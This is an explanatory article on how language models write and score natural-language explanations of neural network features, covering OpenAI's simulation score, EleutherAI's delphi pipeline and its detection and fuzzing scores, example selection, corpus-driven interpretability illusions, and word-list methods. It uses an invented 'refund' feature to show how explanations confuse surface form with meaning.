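# Natural-language explanations of neural network features: describing meaning rather than surface form

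## Features, explanations, and the difference between form and meaning

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. A common procedure is to pick one internal unit of a model, collect the passages on which it responds most strongly, and have a second language model write a short phrase describing what they have in common. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical results. Such a phrase is called an explanation, though some papers call it a description, a label or an interpretation. An explanation can be wrong because it names something unrelated to what the unit responds to. It can also be wrong because it names a repeated word when the unit responds to an idea, or an idea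 when the unit responds only to a word.

### From neurons to features

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for every token at each layer. The smallest unit built into the model is the neuron. Feldhus and Kopf define it as one intermediate dimension of a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that works on each token separately, and count it as firing when its value is positive. Researchers tried to explain neurons first, but found that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which no short phrase can cover.

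The usual explanation for this is superposition. A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, but most of them are absent from any given text, so the network can represent each one with its own combination of neurons and let the combinations overlap. Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that training can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. Their example has a single on/off neuron and four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but can only assign equal probability to the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7.

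In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, reopened the dispute over how polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role, and denies that superposition caused the early examples of polysemanticity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find one dominant role for most neurons in a related model, though they grant that some are genuinely polysemantic. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. This finding is more relevant to how much there is to interpret at each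 token than to what any one neuron means.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two facts are unrelated except that they share the word. The automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

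Most tools still rest on learned units rather than neurons, and the commonest source of those is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one fixed vector for each strength that is not zero:

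x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Each term in the sum is a feature. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i at this token, the vector dᵢ is its decoder direction, and b is a constant offset. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two goals of training. The reconstructed vector should be close to the original, and the sum of the activations should be as small as possible, which drives most of them to zero. The weight on this sparsity penalty sets the balance between the two goals. Too much sparsity makes the reconstruction lose information, while too little makes the features harder to interpret. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

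A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately using few active features, and neither goal requires those features to be meaningful. The expectation that a feature will correspond to something a person can name is an assumption about the model, and it has to be checked for each feature.

There are many features to check. Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a Google release, supplies SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used only one SAE of 16,384 features at each of the 62 layers of the largest of these models, which still gives about a million features.

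### Explanations written by machine

At this scale, language models have to write the explanations, and a model that does so is called the explainer. It reads activating examples, which are stretches of text on which the feature has a non-zero activation. Usually it reads the ones with the strongest activations, called top-activating examples. Another model, the scorer, then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. It can predict the activation strength on each token (simulation), pick out whole texts that activate the feature (detection), or judge whether marked tokens activate it (fuzzing).

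Researchers use explanations of features to audit models for unwanted behaviour, to choose which features to strengthen or weaken when steering a model's output, and to interpret circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes something. An explanation that confuses form with meaning causes errors in all three uses. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might only track the word "lie". An auditor who relies on that label will miss deceit expressed in other words, and someone who steers with the feature may change the model's vocabulary without changing its behaviour. A circuit containing the feature will seem to involve the concept of honesty when it only passes on information about a word.

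### The reword test

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept", and gives the phrase "I like cats" as an example. The phrase contains the word "cats" and is also about cats, so it doesn't show whether the detector responds to the word or the topic.

The surface form of a text is its particular tokens, word shapes, phrases, punctuation and grammar. Its meaning is what it says or is about, which a paraphrase preserves. An explanation of a feature can describe either. For Feldhus and Kopf, concepts range from words that start with "anti-", through grammatical roles such as direct objects, to the names of capital cities. To find out where a feature falls in this range, one can reword the text without changing its meaning, or use the same word in a different sense, and check whether the feature still fires.

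An invented example will serve throughout. Suppose that a feature's strongest examples all contain the word "refund". The feature may follow that word, or it may follow the idea of getting money back. The two hypotheses agree on every example in hand and disagree on others:

| Invented sentence | If the feature follows the word | If it follows the idea |
|---|---|---|
| "The shop gave me a refund." | fires | fires |
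| "The shop reimbursed me in full." | silent | fires |
| "I sent it back and had my money returned." | silent | fires |
| "The crossword answer was refund." | fires | silent |

"Refund" has few other senses, which is why the last sentence uses a crossword. That half of the test is easier with words that have several distinct senses, and real SAEs provide examples. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports a feature in Gemma 2 9B that covered both baked cookies and web browser cookies, and another that covered both sudden flashes and Adobe's Flash software. Each feature responded to the same word in different senses. An SAE trained with an extra penalty had a separate feature for each sense, so the underlying model did not force the senses to be merged.

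Karne measured the effect of rewording on 300 sentences, using paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence and of its paraphrase, and divided the number active in both by the number active in either. This overlap averaged 0.63 between English sentences and their English paraphrases, where 1.0 would mean no change. It was still 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, even though the two share neither words nor alphabet, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. A good deal of what SAE features pick up therefore survives rewording.

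Single features follow an idea only to a degree, and less dependably than the averages suggest. Karne took features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels named a topic or content. These features failed to fire on English paraphrases of the same sentences 14.8% of the time at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53. The failure rate for features in general is probably higher, because these had already passed one test of meaning. But Karne read only the last token, so some of the misses might not have counted as misses if the whole sentence had been checked.

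Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran both halves of the test on features that earlier methods would have labelled "reasoning". In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between worked-out reasoning and ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into the web text, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active, though even a small effect counted. They then used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for 248 features that had not reacted. For the rewording half, Gemini had to paraphrase the reasoning passages that activated each feature most strongly until the activation fell below 5% of its maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature.

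The second result is weaker than it seems, since the adversary had up to ten rounds per feature and needed only a few successes. Several of the features also responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down", not just to single words. "Reasoning" would still have been the wrong label for them, because such a phrase is not a process of thought.

### Where the error enters

When an explanation describes a feature at the wrong level, such as by saying it responds to surface form when it responds to meaning, the problem can come from the feature, the evidence shown to the explainer, the required format of the explanation, or the score.

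The feature may simply be lexical. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, point out that an SAE that reconstructs one token's activation at a time is rewarded for capturing wording and formatting as well as content. Their example is a feature that seems to mark backtracking in an argument but fires on "wait", so it also fires on "Please wait by the entrance". To see how common this is, they sampled 1,000 random features from an ordinary SAE and examined ten contexts that strongly activated each one. They counted a feature as semantic if at least six of the ten contexts shared a stable concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could account for them. Only 17.2% met this standard, though the rest are not necessarily all lexical, since a feature with no clear pattern also fails.

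Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect lexical features. Reasoning can be worded in countless ways, so in their model its trace in the activations spreads thinly over many directions, while a cue like "wait" sits in one. A sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets any smaller strength to zero. As an illustration, if the cue has strength 1 in one direction and the rest has total length 1 spread over 100 directions, each has a strength of about 0.1. A penalty that subtracts 0.2 then leaves the cue at 0.8 and, by their bound, leaves on average under 6% of the squared length of the rest. This idealised calculation doesn't model how an SAE trains, but it shows how a sparsity penalty can favour lexical features even though it doesn't distinguish words from anything else.

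For a feature of this kind, the correct explanation is "the word 'wait'" rather than "reconsidering a plan", so a method that always produced more abstract explanations would do worse.

For other features, the problem is the evidence. If every example shown to the explainer contains "refund", both readings fit, and no explainer can tell which is right. This is especially likely with top-activating examples. Suppose the invented feature does follow the idea, but reaches 10 on "refund" and only 4 on "reimbursed". A list of its strongest examples will then contain no "reimbursed". Frequency bias, the tendency of explainers to favour whatever recurs most often, makes this worse. Agreement between explainers does not help much either. Karne found nearly the same pattern of failures with labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, and took this as a sign that the features are at fault. But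 the same pattern would also arise if both explainers had worked from equally narrow examples.

The required format can make an explanation more abstract or more literal, regardless of the evidence. Feldhus and Kopf note that most methods for neurons ask for a single description per unit, and that this description varies with the prompt and the explainer and tends to be broad and generic. An explainer told to name the concept may write "getting money back", while one told to list the tokens may write "refund". A very short explanation may be ambiguous. For example, "refunds" names both the word and the idea, and each reader will assume one or the other.

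Finally, the score may not distinguish the levels, or may favor the wrong one. Suppose a scorer must sort ten texts on which the invented feature is active, all containing "refund", from ten random texts. The explanations "the word 'refund'" and "getting money back" will both score perfectly. If the scorer must instead predict activations token by token on the same texts, the lexical explanation is likely to score higher even when the feature responds to the idea, because it identifies exactly which token to mark. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model given their neuron descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, when the alternative was random text. Such a result is good evidence that a description has the right subject, but testing whether it has the right level requires texts that random sampling seldom finds, such as one about a reimbursement that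 never uses the word "refund".

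## The standard method: OpenAI's simulation score and EleutherAI's pipeline

Most tools for explaining features derive from a method that OpenAI published in May 2023, some months before SAEs came into wide use. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still calls this method the dominant framework.

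### Explaining and simulating a neuron

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token. For each neuron, it kept the five excerpts with the highest single activations. GPT-4 then received these excerpts as a list, with each token and its activation on a separate line, and wrote a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* gives a typical explanation, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

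To score the explanation, GPT-4 read it again without the activations and predicted a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token of some test excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. With sₜ for the predicted and aₜ for the true activation at token t, and s̄ and ā for their averages:

score = Σ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σ (aₜ − ā)² )

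A score of 1 means that the predictions have a perfect positive linear relationship with the neuron's activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so a scorer that always predicts half the true activation, such as 5 instead of 10, still scores 1.

Bills and colleagues also had a more expensive test, which they treated as the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula:

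ablation score = 1 − E[ D(simulated, original) ] / E[ D(mean, original) ]

Here D is a distance between two sets of next-token probabilities (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over tokens). "Simulated" is the model running with the neuron's predicted activations, and "mean" is the model with the neuron fixed at its average value. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Correlation tracked this score reasonably well, so the team mostly used correlation.

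The scores were low, averaging 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the released data and notes that scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI's announcement reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) put the number at about 1,700, still under 0.6% of the total.

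OpenAI found two ways to raise scores. The first was to revise the explanations. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the team measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation based on the results. A counterexample can distinguish between two explanations that fit the original excerpts equally well, and later methods take this idea much further. The second way was to explain directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. Starting from a random direction in the activations of layer 10, the team alternated between explaining the direction and adjusting it to correlate better with the explanation's predictions. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. So the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves, although a direction adjusted to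 fit its explanation will naturally fit it well.

### What a high simulation score can hide

Huang and colleagues explain that OpenAI computed the score on only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Because the formula multiplies deviations, the strongest activations affect the score most. Suppose the invented "refund" feature responds to the idea of getting money back. Each of the five strong excerpts has one "refund" with activation 10, one random excerpt has a "reimbursed" with activation 4, and every other token is at 0. A scorer using the explanation "the word 'refund'" correctly predicts the five 10s but predicts 0 for "reimbursed". The simulation score over all 640 tokens is still 0.98. Usually the random excerpts would not contain "reimbursed", and the score would be 1.

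The opposite mistake, an explanation that is too broad, is just as easy to miss. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts reveals the error is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%.

They then audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fitted the explanation. Precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not activate on about a third of the phrases that fitted their explanations. Recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered only half of the sequences that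 activated the neurons. Among the 300, the simulation score did not predict which explanations would do well (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

In several of their examples, the explanation is at the wrong level of abstraction. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One explained as reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". In both cases GPT-4 named a whole category, but the neuron responded to only some of its words. A third neuron, explained as "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", fired in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist", so the word alone was too coarse a description. Each result comes from a single sentence and might differ in another context, but the examples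 show errors in both directions among the method's best explanations.

The format of the evidence also affected the score, at least for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced OpenAI's token-by-token list with ordinary text, either with square brackets around the most active tokens or followed by a list of them. This cut the prompt from about 2,300 tokens to under 1,000. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.19 with brackets and 0.21 with the list. With GPT-4, every format scored about 0.17. A separate list of active words may encourage an explainer to describe features in terms of words, which the simulation score would not have penalised.

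Researchers can still use OpenAI's original format on Neuronpedia, a public site that collects features and their explanations. Its *oai_token-act-pair* page offers the format with later explainers such as GPT-4o. One recent explanation there is "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises", shown beside an excerpt containing "small and medium enterprises". The excerpt fits equally well with a feature for the phrase or one for the kind of business.

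### EleutherAI's pipeline

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adapted the method to SAE features in July 2024. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) give the full account in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which comes with an open-source library called delphi. They mainly studied SAEs for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The pipeline first runs 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large text collection, through the model in 256-token passages and stores every non-zero activation. For each feature, it then selects 40 activating examples and trims them to 32 tokens. Each example has double angle brackets around the active tokens and a list of their activations at the end, similar to the bracketed prompt of Lee and colleagues. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, writes one short explanation from all 40 examples. Paulo and colleagues accept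 that features that depend on a longer stretch of text are likely to be explained badly. These may include features for themes that build up over a paragraph.

The prompt introduces the marked tokens as "special words", which draws attention to vocabulary, but it also instructs the explainer to summarise the patterns instead ("Don't focus on giving examples of important tokens"). One example answer in the prompt summarises phrases such as "over the moon" as "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". An explainer that follows this example will tend to name a category even where a list of words would be more accurate.

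Paulo and colleagues also wanted a different kind of score. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they argue that an explanation should first of all distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Four of their five new scores test this, and the fifth tests the feature's effect on the model's output. The costs below are for Llama 3.1 70B as scorer and 100 test texts per feature, except for the embedding score, which uses a much smaller model.

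| Score | What the scorer has to do | Measure | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict an activation for every token | Correlation | $3,600 or $18,700 |
| Detection | Pick out the whole texts that activate the feature | Balanced accuracy | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Pick out the texts in which the marks sit on active tokens | Balanced accuracy | $676 |
| Embedding | Rank texts by their similarity to the explanation | AUROC | about $50 |
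| Surprisal | Predict the text itself, with and without the explanation | AUROC | no estimate |
| Intervention | Predict the explanation from text written with the feature strengthened | Gain in log-probability | no estimate |

The lower price for simulation applies when the scorer handles a text in one pass, which requires token probabilities that the providers of the leading closed models don't release. Otherwise the scorer must go token by token. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer, going token by token costs about $219,000 per 100,000 features, compared with $5,500 for detection. Writing the explanations costs only about $200 per million features.

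In detection, the scorer sees the explanation and five unmarked texts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating texts that it accepts and the share of non-activating texts that it rejects:

detection score = ½ · (accepted activating texts / all activating texts + rejected non-activating texts / all non-activating texts)

Fuzzing uses the same formula, but the question is whether the marked tokens are the right ones. In EleutherAI's first version, every text activated the feature. Five out of seven texts had their active tokens marked, and the rest had the same average number of marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) argues that the way such items are constructed can create shortcuts that let a rule score well without using the explanation.

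For the embedding score, a small model of 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each test text into vectors, and the angle between them measures similarity. The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, with 0.5 as chance. Surprisal scoring ranks the texts differently. For a text x and explanation z, it computes

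v(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the text and z₀ is an uninformative stand-in, "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation makes activating texts more predictable than it makes others.

Intervention scoring covers features whose effect on the output is easier to describe than the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. They have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally (g) and once with the feature strengthened (i), and ask how much better a scorer can predict the explanation z from the second continuation:

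S = average over prompts of [ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, which would be trivial to describe. Interventions are therefore compared only at a fixed strength, defined as the average KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that look unexplained from their inputs have effects that can be described.

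### Where the scores disagree

Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, but only 0.44 with detection scores and 0.28 with embedding scores. Simulation and fuzzing both depend on finding the right token, while detection and embedding depend on recognising the right kind of text, which is closer to identifying what the text is about.

Two features show how word-level and text-level scores can differ. The first was explained as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", mostly in formal or descriptive writing. This explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a scorer shown a marked "is" could tell that it fit, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost every text contains such verbs. The second was explained as words for movement and progression in a sequence of events. This explanation scored 0.74 on embedding, because the texts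 did mostly involve movement, but only 0.04 on simulation, because the scorer marked the wrong words. A large difference between the two kinds of score is therefore useful evidence about what an explanation has missed. It doesn't correspond exactly to the difference between form and meaning, though, since a feature can respond to an idea and still fire on only one token.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 explanations in context. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and embedding (0.32). But the rating scale gave its top grade to an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", which favors token-level scores.

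### A detection score worked through

Suppose again that the "refund" feature responds to the idea of getting money back, and that 1,000 texts in the collection activate it. The 600 that activate it most strongly contain the word "refund". The next 300 express the idea in other words, such as "reimbursed" or "had my money returned". The weakest 100 have no obvious connection with it, as often happens with faint activations. Paulo and colleagues test with 100 activating texts and 100 random non-activating ones. They rank the activating texts by strength and take ten from each tenth (decile), which in this example gives 60 texts with "refund", 30 reworded ones and 10 faint ones.

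A scorer given "the word 'refund'" accepts 60 of the 100 activating texts and, we assume, rejects all 100 random ones, so the detection score is ½ · (0.60 + 1.00) = 0.80. The table uses invented but plausible counts to compare this score with those of two other explanations, and with the results of a test that draws only from the strongest activating texts.

| Explanation | Activating texts accepted | Random texts rejected | Score, all deciles | Score, strongest only |
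|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'refund'" | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| "getting money back" | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| "payments and money" | 93 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The explanation that describes the idea scores well above the one that describes the word when tested on all deciles, but marginally below it when tested on only the strongest texts. The third explanation is far too broad, yet it scores only 0.01 below the correct one because few random texts are about money at all. Detection is poor at catching overly abstract explanations for the same reason. If the feature responded only to the word "refund", every activating text would contain that word, and "getting money back" would still score 0.99. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* proposes searching by similarity, instead of sampling at random, to find the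 close negatives that would expose the error.

EleutherAI makes a similar point with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that covers every "stop" is too broad, and one that covers only "don't" is too narrow. The broad explanation has high recall, and a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

### Which examples the explainer sees

The same 1,000 texts show why the choice of examples matters for writing the explanation. The 40 strongest all contain "refund", so they fit both readings. Taking four from each decile instead gives 24 texts with "refund", 12 with other wordings and 4 faint ones. The explanation "the word 'refund'" then fails on 12 examples, which should steer the explainer toward what the wordings share. This is about the simplest way to make the evidence more diverse, because it selects from stored activations and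 needs no new text or extra model. Drawing 40 texts at random gives the same mix on average, since each decile holds the same number of texts, but sampling by decile makes the mix vary less from draw to draw.

When thousands of texts activate a feature, a slightly stronger response to "refund" than to its synonyms is enough to make all the top-ranked examples contain "refund".

EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing the examples used to write explanations for an SAE on GPT-2: the top 10 to 40 examples, samples from the top 200, random samples from the whole range, and a half-and-half mixture. Explanations from the top examples did worse than those from the whole range. Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on over 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. Median fuzzing scores were 0.73 for top examples, 0.76 for random ones and 0.77 for an even spread over the range of activations. The corresponding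 detection scores were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.74. Top examples had the highest embedding score, at 0.70, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 for the other two. These differences are small compared with the variation between features, as the middle half of fuzzing scores for top examples ranged from 0.64 to 0.83.

The averages obscure a tradeoff. Explanations written from the top-activating examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts, but they recognised fewer activating texts as the activations weakened. Explanations written from examples across the range of activations held up better on weak activations but were more often too vague. Two features from the paper illustrate these weaknesses.

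For the first feature, the strongest examples led the explainer to "The concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects, in contexts from chemistry to computing. Examples from the whole distribution led it to words for separation together with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. This second explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the buffer explanation. The strongest examples shared both a word and a concept, and the explainer's first explanation covered only the concept. The weaker examples showed that the spelling also mattered. More diverse examples therefore corrected an explanation that was too abstract, which is the reverse of the "refund" case.

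For the second feature, the strongest examples produced an explanation about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it. This explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The wider sample produced an explanation about tokens near prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above chance. EleutherAI notes that weak activations tend to be less related to what a feature is about. An explainer that has to account for all of them may describe grammar instead, because grammar is the one thing that any set of sentences has in common.

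According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues had found the opposite, that highly activating examples helped the explainer more than random ones. The two results are compatible because each group found that the most useful examples were those that resembled its test. OpenAI drew its random examples from all text, where a neuron seldom fires, and half of its test excerpts were top-activating. EleutherAI's random examples all activated the feature, and its tests covered the whole range of activations. EleutherAI acknowledges that this resemblance affected its own result. Some of the measured benefit of a spread therefore comes from the scoring method, and the case for using one depends on wanting an explanation that also holds for weak activations.

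Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 had a smaller effect, raising the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and using 60 brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made no clear difference to scores in the later study and led to vaguer explanations in EleutherAI's first tests. Paulo and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human wrote explanations with similar fuzzing and detection scores.

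### The text collection

However a researcher samples the activations, all the examples come from one collection of text, and that collection may itself be narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much this can matter. BERT is an early language model that represents a sentence with 768 numbers, and the paper calls each of these a neuron. (They are coordinates of the model's final output, so they are not quite the feed-forward neurons that OpenAI explained.)

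The team looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221. Among questions from Quora, these were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they described people handling objects, such as a character pulling out a document or taking a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list looks coherent by itself and would lead to a confident explanation, but the three explanations would be unrelated.

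To see how general this was, annotators examined lists of ten top sentences for 25 random neurons, drawn from four collections. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Annotators found patterns about as often, in 82% of cases, for random directions, which the model has no particular reason to use. So a pattern shared by a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

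Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a small region of possible sentences. A simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection a sentence came from, so the strongest sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each collection. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will include near neighbours, which share a topic or form even if the direction is unrelated to it. The third is that the annotators varied in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per list.

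Some directions also had a stable meaning. The team counted how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would give. Many of the words involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", so some of the patterns that held across collections were themselves about surface form.

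SAE features are sparser than BERT's coordinates, and a feature that rarely fires has fewer chances to fire on unrelated text. But the choice of text collection still affects which features can be explained. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of the features in a layer never fired on their 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2. With the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. The features that did fire got similar median detection scores from the two collections, 0.74 and 0.76. The pipeline therefore works about equally well on either collection, but two collections could still produce different explanations of the same feature with equally high scores, as they would have for neuron 221.

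## Choosing diverse words: the mutual-information method

If a feature's strongest passages all repeat one phrase, an explainer could compare the feature's vector with the vectors of single words instead of reading passages. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, and explain each SAE feature with a list of ten words. They want to correct frequency bias, which they say favours recurring wording over topics. In one of their examples, a feature's five strongest passages all end in "the impact of social media on", and two are identical. A word list can't repeat itself in this way, because each word appears only once in the vocabulary.

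### One topic and many local patterns

The argument for frequency bias starts from a topic model, a statistical model in which the subject of a text determines which words are likely. The subject is a vector c₀. At each position in the text it takes a small random step ε, so that by position n it has become

cₙ = c₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The probability of a word w at that position is proportional to exp(v(w) · cₙ), where v(w) is the word's vector and the dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. Leaving aside normalising terms, the log-probability of a whole text then has one part that depends on the shared subject c₀ and another that depends on the steps. Wu and colleagues call c₀ the discourse topic and treat the steps as linguistic patterns, so by their count a text of N tokens has one topic and N linguistic patterns.

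They expect this imbalance to affect both the SAE and the explanations of its features. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately, so a single feature may store both a topic and a local pattern. An explainer that reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly will then see mostly the local pattern. A new way of writing explanations can help only with the second problem, because it leaves the SAE unchanged. Wu and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their method.

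The counting is the weakest part of the argument. Topics look rare only because they are counted once per text, while local patterns are counted once per token. In the topic model, c₀ contributes to the probability of every word, so a text of 200 tokens gives an SAE trained on single tokens 200 examples of the topic, but perhaps only one of any particular phrase. A feature for the topic would help reconstruct all 200 activations, so it should be well worth learning.

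The steps are also unlikely to be linguistic patterns. Each step stays in the sum for the rest of the text, so it is a drift in subject, such as a review of a shop turning into a complaint about its returns policy. The model draws each word from the discourse vector alone, so it ignores the neighbouring words that grammar and set phrases depend on. The remaining point is that ordinary SAEs treat tokens one at a time. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism, and their count of semantic features supports it better than the derivation does.

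Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from the same family of models and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that a document's vector is the sum of many small contributions from different topics, plus noise. Under that assumption, minimising the usual SAE objective, including its sparsity penalty, finds the most probable mixture of topics, so the SAE's features would be themes. The two papers differ mainly in what they model. Girrbach and Akata use one vector per document, which can capture little about patterns at single tokens, while Wu and colleagues explain an SAE that works on every token. So neither derivation can show what a token-level SAE contains.

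A third possibility is that topics are represented by groups of features rather than by single features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in an SAE whose features can stay active across several tokens, groups of features that fire together follow subjects such as sports, clinical studies and family. If ordinary SAEs are similar, even a perfect explanation of one feature would describe only part of a topic.

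The passages that Wu and colleagues print are mixed evidence for frequency bias. One feature's strongest passages all end in "again" but cover unrelated subjects, including marketing content, a school, a ceiling and an echo in a valley. "The word 'again'" is therefore probably the correct explanation and not a symptom of bias. Another feature's strongest passages are requests for ways to hide poison in someone's food or slip a drug into a drink. Their wording varies, but a language model identified the shared intention and summarised them as "Malicious intent related to food tampering or drugging". Top-activating passages can evidently reveal an idea when they happen to express it in different ways.

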